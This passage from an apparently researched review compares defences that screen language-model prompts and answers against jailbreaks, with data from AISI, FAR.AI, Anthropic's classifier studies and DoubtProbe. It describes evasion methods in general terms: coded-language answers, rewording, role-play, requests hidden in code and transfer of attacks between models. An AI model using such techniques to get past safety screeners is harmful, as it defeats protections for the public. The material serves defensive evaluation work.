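| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. Either way, a test that stopped after one round would have found almost no successful attacks, and the success rate was still rising at round 15.

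In a follow-up on three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. An attacker with the same number of tries but no access to that history won none. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to put down to chance, so in these scenarios seeing the history helped the attacker far more than repeated tries did.

Jain and colleagues also saved the winning sequences of prompts and replayed them, and found that they worked again 67% of the time on the same model but only 12% of the time on a different one. This helps explain why a new defence can look strong in a static test. The old prompts were mostly tuned to other systems, and many would have failed even against a weak defence. Similarly, if an attacker developed prompts on a private copy of DATDP, many of them might fail against the real service if it used a different evaluator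 model.

Transfer between models was very uneven, though. Sequences developed against GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while those developed against Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. An attacker might therefore benefit from practising on a stronger model than their target.

In another small test, giving the defender a memory of earlier rounds cut the attacker's win rate from 57% to 31%. DATDP evaluates each message separately, so it can't detect that a user keeps revising the same blocked request.

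Better instructions helped against some attacks but not others. The researchers added a paragraph telling the defender to trust its original task over later text that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 41% to 26%. It fell to zero in two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, but didn't change in one about protecting a password. A developer can rewrite DATDP's instruction just as easily, but each change will probably fix only some weaknesses.

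The defending models in this benchmark had no separate screener, so the success rates don't predict how often an attacker would get past one.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

A screener that a determined attacker can beat may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues themselves call filters a useful but limited part of a defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Many attackers probably copy a known jailbreak and give up if it fails, and a static test approximates them fairly well. For more persistent attackers, we need to know how much time or money a successful attack takes.

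The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this by having experts search companies' systems for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert took 10 minutes to find such a jailbreak for biological misuse on one leading system, using a publicly known weakness. On another system, released six months later, it took more than seven hours and a new method. AISI attributes such improvements to extra layers of protection, including monitors that check conversations in real time.

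Even so, AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's team of attackers, said that jailbreaking recent models took from about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the provider. More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak, so a developer can't count on the next model to solve the problem.

The figures for 2026 are similar. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives the same time for what seems to be the same test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

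The pattern continued with OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. The security company Penligent says that, according to the model's system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the specific attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. AISI has also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so expert time may not remain the main requirement for an attack.

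The research nonprofit FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak methods, then estimated what an attacker would spend to find a combination that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every area tested, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, less than $300 was enough. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

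The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with AISI's success against GPT-5.6 within hours, because AISI used experts and tested pre-launch versions, while FAR.AI's main figures assume a low-effort attacker with a toolkit of known methods. FAR.AI acknowledges that an expert who learns from each result could do better, and for some models this increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. A skilled attacker can therefore break a system within hours even if it is very expensive to break with known methods.

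All these measurements cover whole systems, which combine trained refusals with several kinds of monitoring, so we can't tell how much of the effort went into getting past a prompt screener. An attacker can also reuse a universal jailbreak. Seven hours spent developing one works out to about four minutes per request if the attacker uses it for 100 requests. The protection therefore depends partly on how quickly the developer notices the jailbreak and blocks it.

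OpenAI says its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is considerably more robust. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the refusal rate doesn't measure how long an expert would need to find a jailbreak that works.

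## What makes a screener hold up against unfamiliar attacks, and at what cost?

The closest anyone can get to testing a screener on attacks that don't exist yet is to leave one kind of attack out of its training and then test it on that kind, or to pay people to invent new attacks. Anthropic has done both with its own screeners, so the evidence on those is the most detailed, although it comes from the company that built them.

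### Screening the answer as well as the prompt

Output screening should help most against rewording and role-play, where a harmful answer is often easier to recognise than the request, and least against attacks that split a task into parts, because each answer is harmless on its own.

In DATDP's small trial of output screening, the Llama evaluator blocked only 76% of harmful answers, though it blocked the answers to all three prompts that had got past the prompt screener. An evaluator that blocks 76% of harmful answers would block three out of three about 44% of the time (0.76³), so this is hardly any evidence that it does better on the prompts the screener misses.

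Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, give stronger evidence. Their system has an input classifier that screens prompts and an output classifier that screens answers. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with different defences on a sample of prompts that people had written to attack the system. With only its own safety training, Claude gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure was low, probably because the attackers had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers.

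Anthropic's output classifier predicts after every token whether the target's full answer will be harmful, and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. Some harmful text could appear before then. When Sharma and colleagues cut the blocked answers off where the classifier would have stopped them, 117 still contained harmful information, or about 1.2% of the attempts in the test.

Attackers can also disguise the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past Anthropic's earlier system by having the target reply in coded language. The output classifier saw only the answer, so it couldn't always tell what the code stood for. The paper instead uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. Attackers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often per query, but it used 50% more computing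 power.

Disguising an answer also makes it less accurate. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack that disguises answers and to 32% under another. These drops support the conflicting-demands argument, but the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Training on a written policy

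Anthropic trains its classifiers from a written list of forbidden and permitted topics, which it calls a constitution. For chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include obtaining restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include school chemistry and household products. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers on each topic. The team translates and paraphrases this material and adds known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. Another automated process generates further attacks. The team trains the classifiers on all of this and a large set of harmless text.

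This should work on unfamiliar attacks because the classifier is trained on the same forbidden content in many disguises, so it can do better by learning to recognise the content than by memorising each disguise. Consistent with this explanation, adding more types of disguise to the training data generally improved the catch rate at a fixed false positive rate, and larger input classifiers lost less accuracy on unfamiliar prompts than smaller ones.

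To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, and about 183 took an active part. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. It estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. Nine contained more than six answers at that level.

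The most successful participants mostly reworded questions until they looked innocent, or got very long answers that earned points from the automatic grader. Sharma and colleagues conclude that they fooled the grader more than they fooled the classifiers, because many of the answers were not very useful. Still, some real information got through, and rewording is the method most other screeners have struggled with.

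This early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A screener this strict will stop many attacks just by blocking so much, so we can infer little from the result about a product people would want to use.

The team then trained smaller, less strict classifiers for chemical weapons only. They tested these on 5,681 jailbreak attempts using techniques absent from the training data, including some new ones designed to get past classifiers. The guarded system refused more than 95%, compared with 14% for Claude alone. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

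The 95% figure is good evidence that varied training helps a screener stop unfamiliar attacks. But people spent thousands of hours attacking the strict version, while the more practical version faced only automated tests.

The same experiment is also the closest thing to a comparison between DATDP's approach and special training. Sharma and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an LLM evaluator in three ways: asking for an immediate verdict, asking for step-by-step reasoning first, and giving it 32 worked examples. Although the trained classifiers used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, they stopped more attacks and raised refusals less than any of these evaluators, and they also cost less to run. None of the three evaluators used DATDP's instruction or repeated votes, and Sharma and colleagues developed the trained classifiers themselves, but the result is still serious evidence for a developer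 choosing between the two approaches.

### The 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues built three successors and tested each with paid attackers. In the table, a "serious weakness" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. A "universal" attack got answers to all eight in that much detail.

| System | Attackers' queries | Serious weaknesses | Universal attacks | Computing cost, relative to earlier system | Real traffic refused |
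|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The two-stage version saves money by running a cheap classifier on every exchange and passing only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. The cheap classifier can be oversensitive, because a false alarm at that stage uses some extra computing power but doesn't block the user. It can't be too lax, though, because any attack it misses never reaches the better classifier.

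In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the target model's internal activity into a harm score. The target produces this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a trained classifier, and the system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%.

Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is difficult because each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, even though a harmful answer may begin with harmless sentences. Ordinary training would teach the probe to give those sentences high harm scores too. The team's method averages the score over 16 tokens at a time and gives most weight to the passages with the highest scores. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score and raise the score if harmful text follows.

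The probe and the classifier made mistakes that were less similar than those of two trained classifiers, so combining them caught more attacks than either did alone. This may help against unfamiliar attacks, because an attacker has to fool two quite different methods. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the classifiers did.

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to develop. This is probably an improvement over the earlier system, but the numbers are small. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the team changed some of the questions and the payments between rounds.

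The two-stage result shows the limits of paid testing. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal attack on that version, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final version may have similar weaknesses that 1,736 hours of testing missed.

The drop in refusals is also smaller than the paper's comparison suggests. The paper compares the final version's 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the team's rebuilt copy of the earlier system refused only 0.073%. The saving in computing power is much clearer. If the rebuilt system used about as much computing power as the original, the final version would add less than 1% to what the target model uses.

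### Evaluators that reason over a policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard falls between a guard model and an LLM evaluator. OpenAI trained it to judge text, but the developer supplies the policy each time. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) describes it as an open-weight safety reasoning model, released in 2025 with either 20 or 120 billion parameters. In *CourtGuard* (2026), the model received a detailed safety policy, the text to judge and a setting for how much to reason. It then wrote out its reasoning and gave a separate verdict.

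As with DATDP, a developer can cover a new subject by editing the policy, without new training. Reasoning should also help with requests hidden among other material or made part of a story, since the model can identify the request before it decides. Reasoning won't help if the necessary information is in another conversation.

The evidence that it works on unfamiliar attacks is thin. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) gave the 20-billion-parameter version a policy with the same 14 hazard categories as LlamaGuard. It resisted jailbreaks better than LlamaGuard, which suggests that its advantage didn't come from a broader policy. But the paper's own method, which trains the target to draft an answer and then check it, did better on three attacks that use rewording, persuasion and nested stories. LlamaGuard also graded the results, so its blind spots could have affected the scores.

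In Luo and Han's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b also did about as badly against ReNeLLM's rewordings as WildGuard, which gives a label without reasoning at length.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size, training and policy. A cleaner test would run one evaluator at several reasoning settings, with the same policy and unfamiliar attacks, and adjust the threshold each time to keep the false positive rate equal. There doesn't seem to be a published test like this. Sharma and colleagues cite OpenAI research from 2024 in which more reasoning made models harder to attack, but note that it also makes them slower and more expensive.

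### Restating the request before judging it

A screener can also look for signs that a message is hiding something. *DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with three model calls. The first turns the message into a structured outline. The second rebuilds the message from the outline alone. The third compares the rebuilt message with the original and blocks the message if something important is missing.

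Suppose someone hides a question about a recipe by scattering its words through a computer program. The outline may include only the request to complete the program, so the message rebuilt from it won't mention a recipe. The mismatch between the original and rebuilt messages shows that the outline left something out. The check can therefore work even when the model that wrote the outline missed the hidden question.

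This depends on the rebuilding step not having access to the original message. If two different messages produce the same outline, no method of rebuilding can reliably recover both, so whatever the outline leaves out stays missing. A fluent cover story could still survive the process intact, so DoubtProbe also runs a direct check for danger, much like DATDP's evaluator, and blocks the message if either check flags it.

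The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-72B, an open model that also ran the checks. SelfDefend appears in its better version.

| Attack | No defence | SelfDefend | Comparison only | Danger check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play (DAN) | 42.8% | 37.4% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |
| Automatic rewording (PAIR) | 45.1% | 15.9% | 34.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Requests hidden in code (CodeAttack) | 15.2% | 7.6% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |

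The comparison worked very well on requests hidden in code but made almost no difference to role-play. Adding it to the danger check brought no improvement on rewording. This method would help a developer worried about hidden or scattered requests much more than one worried about fluent jailbreaks.

We can't tell from these results whether DoubtProbe works on ciphers, because none of CodeAttack's 520 cipher prompts succeeded even against the undefended model. The figure for hidden requests comes mainly from prompts in one style of code, which succeeded 97% of the time without a defence and 0.2% of the time with DoubtProbe.

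Yin and colleagues also let three attack programs adapt to the defended system, and the programs succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 harmful requests. PAIR's success rate rose from about 5% with old prompts to 10% when it could adapt to the defence. This rise is much smaller than those Nasr and colleagues found for most of the defences they tested, but the attack programs were standard ones, and a person or a stronger search might do better.

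DoubtProbe wrongly refused 2.2% of ordinary instructions and 1.6% of harmless requests that look suspicious. When Llama-3.1-70B replaced Qwen as both target and checker, the rates rose to 6.8% and 2.3%. The comparisons with other defences need some caution, because Llama Guard 3 appears to have refused 83% of ordinary instructions in the same tests. That is so far out of line with other studies that something was probably wrong with the set-up.

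The system added 5% to the time users waited, measured on five harmless and five harmful prompts. The delay is small because the checks run while the target writes its answer, which the service holds back until they finish. The service still pays for four extra calls to a 72-billion-parameter model for every message.

### Learning from attacks as they happen

All the methods so far try to recognise an attack the first time it appears. A developer could also accept that some new attacks will succeed, and try to learn from them quickly. Alwin Peng and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as "rapid response", which aims to block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing a few examples. Sharma and colleagues recommend it as an addition to their classifiers. Rapid response won't stop the first users of a new jailbreak, but it could stop others from reusing one that works across many requests.

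Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, update the defence during an attack. A small model rewrites each prompt, rather than blocking it, before the target model receives it. The small model has learned from examples to turn disguised harmful requests back into plain ones, which the target is more likely to refuse. When the target refuses a prompt, the system treats that prompt as harmful and adjusts the rewriting model to make similar refusals more likely. Each attempt should then be harder than the last for an attacker who keeps making small changes to a refused prompt.

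A long series of nearly identical prompts could push the model too far in one direction. To prevent this, the method splits each adjustment into a part that repeats recent adjustments and a part that is new, and keeps only 1% of the repeated part. Removing this step raised attack success on Llama 3 by about 11 percentage points.

The researchers left each attack out of the training data before testing against it, so the results are directly relevant to unfamiliar attacks. On Llama 3, PAIR succeeded 98% of the time without a defence, 61% with the rewriting model, and 31% when that model also kept learning during the attack. Across three target models and five attack methods, the final success rates ranged from 23% to 38%. The continued learning helped, but attackers still succeeded far too often for this to be the only defence.

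The test traffic was also unusually favourable, because a third of it was attacks (about 2,000 harmful prompts and 4,000 harmless ones). On a real service, where attacks are rare, many of the refused prompts would be harmless, and the system would learn to keep refusing them. An attacker might also deliberately send prompts that will be refused, to make the service worse for others. Kaneko and colleagues reduce the risk by retraining on known examples and limiting how far the model can move from its starting point. They measured the quality of answers to harmless prompts, which improved slightly, but not how often the system refused such prompts. They acknowledge that the updates take extra computing power and that entirely new kinds of attack might still get through.

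A simpler way to update DATDP rapidly would be to describe each new trick in the evaluator's instruction. The developer would then need to retest the catch rate and the false positive rate, because a new sentence in the instruction can also affect verdicts on other prompts.

### What companies use

Cunningham and colleagues probably give the most detailed public account of a deployed screener. They ran the final version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting in December 2025, and they describe it as the system that guards that model. They also describe two OpenAI systems from 2025, for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent. In both, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns a high-risk subject such as biology, and only conversations that do go to a second classifier that uses more compute.

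OpenAI's first stage checks what a prompt is about, while Anthropic's checks for harm. Checking the subject could help against unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a new role-play about a virus is still about biology. It would help less if the attacker hid the subject in coded language.

The two companies have therefore moved away from methods like DATDP, which runs a general model several times on every message. They use trained classifiers, read answers as well as prompts, and run the checks that need the most compute on only a small share of traffic. They also concentrate on a few subjects. Anthropic's tests covered only weapons, so we can't tell from them how well its method would protect against requests for malicious software or racist abuse.

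Nobody can give an exact catch rate for real traffic, since that would require knowing about every attack the screener missed. The paid tests are the best available substitute. They also showed that a screener can recognise an attack and still fail if the surrounding software doesn't block the output. In the 2025 programme, one apparently universal jailbreak worked only because a software error let users see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

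### How many honest messages get blocked?

The 250 ordinary prompts that Armstrong and colleagues used are too few to measure a low false positive rate. DATDP with Claude blocked none of them, but a screener that wrongly blocks 1% of such prompts would also block none about 8% of the time (0.99^250). To show with the same confidence that its rate is below 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's final version refuses real traffic, DATDP would have to screen about 5,000 harmless prompts without blocking any.

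Small differences in the false positive rate matter because attacks are rare. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a service that receives a million messages will get 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones. The figures in the table are for a screener that catches all 100 harmful messages.

| False positive rate | Harmless messages blocked | Share of blocked messages that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
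| 1.46% (upper limit for DATDP with Claude) | 14,599 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 2.6% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 16.7% |

At a 1% false positive rate, about 99 of every 100 blocked messages come from honest users, even though the screener catches every attack. The only ways to lower that share are to block fewer harmless messages or to screen traffic in which attacks are more common.

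The harm from blocking a harmless message depends on what happens next. An honest user who sees an error message can rephrase the question. But if the service suspends accounts after three blocks, and each harmless message has an independent 1% chance of being blocked, about 1.4% of honest users would lose their accounts within 50 messages. The limit would also deter attackers who retry, so a developer has to weigh that benefit against the wrongly suspended accounts.

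False positives fall mostly on people whose work involves sensitive subjects, so they aren't independent. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. If chemistry made up 1% of messages and all the extra refusals fell there, an overall rise of 0.38 percentage points would mean refusing an extra 38% of chemistry questions. The real concentration is surely less extreme, but an average over all users can hide a serious problem for a few.

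Over-refusal benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench test this weak spot with harmless requests that look dangerous. PromptGuard failed on XSTest, for example, and ordinary prompts might never have revealed the problem. Developers can also use these benchmarks to set a screener's threshold. Sharma and colleagues allowed their classifiers to raise the refusal rate by at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench and at most 0.5 points on ordinary multi-turn conversations.

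Developers can't use these benchmarks to estimate how many real users will be wrongly refused, because most real users' questions aren't written to sound dangerous. The benchmarks also vary in difficulty. In Yin and colleagues' tests, several defences refused none of the 775 OR-Bench-style prompts but up to 5.6% of ordinary instructions, the opposite of what we would expect. The prompts, which the team generated using OR-Bench's method, may not have looked very suspicious.

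A broad policy will usually block more honest messages than a narrow one. Sharma and colleagues' improved method refused about 1.74% of real traffic with the broader policy on all four kinds of weapon, while the policy on chemical weapons alone raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. DATDP's instruction is broader still, covering "anything that could be dangerous", so its good result on 250 everyday prompts doesn't guarantee a similar result on a service that doctors, chemists or security researchers use.

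Adding screeners also increases false positives, but not always by much. Averaged over both test sets, DoubtProbe's two checks wrongly refused 1.6% and 1.3% of harmless requests when used separately. Together they refused 1.9%, because they often refused the same requests.

### The price of 5 to 25 votes

DATDP's evaluator writes out its reasoning for every vote, and this takes most of the computation when the message is short. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an average of about 233 tokens of reasoning when judging prompts step by step, while an ordinary Claude answer averaged about 607 tokens.

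The table gives a rough estimate, based on these figures, of the cost of screening with DATDP as a share of the cost of the target's answer. It assumes that a message and the evaluator's instruction are 100 tokens each, and that writing a token costs five times as much as reading one.

| Evaluator runs per message | Same model as the target | Small model at 2% of the target's price |
|---|---|---|
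| 1 | 43% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 217% | 4% |
| 12 | 521% | 10% |
| 25 | 1,086% | 22% |

Using a flagship model to check its own prompts with 5 votes would roughly triple the cost of each short exchange. A small model is affordable even with 25 votes but is more likely to miss encoded or subtle requests. Llama's results were nearly as good with 12 votes as with 25, so a developer could halve the cost of screening with little loss, at least on Best-of-N prompts.

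Long conversations cost more to screen. In the sample of Claude.ai traffic that Sharma and colleagues used, inputs averaged more than 19,000 tokens. An evaluator that used the target's model to read an input that long would cost 92% as much as the target's answer if run once and 458% if run five times. Storing the processed text and reusing it for each run would reduce this considerably. Anthropic's trained input classifier avoids most of the expense by producing a single token instead of written reasoning.

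DATDP could also stop voting once the result is certain. With Claude's 5 votes, four noes are enough to pass a message, and with Llama's 25, 17 are. Since nearly all real messages are harmless, this would save about a fifth of the runs with Claude and a third with Llama. Saving that much would require running the votes one at a time, which takes longer than running them all at once.

A developer could save much more by copying the two-stage design and running DATDP only on messages that a cheap classifier flags. If that classifier flagged 5.5% of traffic, as Anthropic's probe does, 5 votes from the target's own model would add about 12% to the cost of short exchanges instead of 217%. The cheap classifier would also have to detect unfamiliar attacks, because DATDP would not check any messages that the classifier missed.
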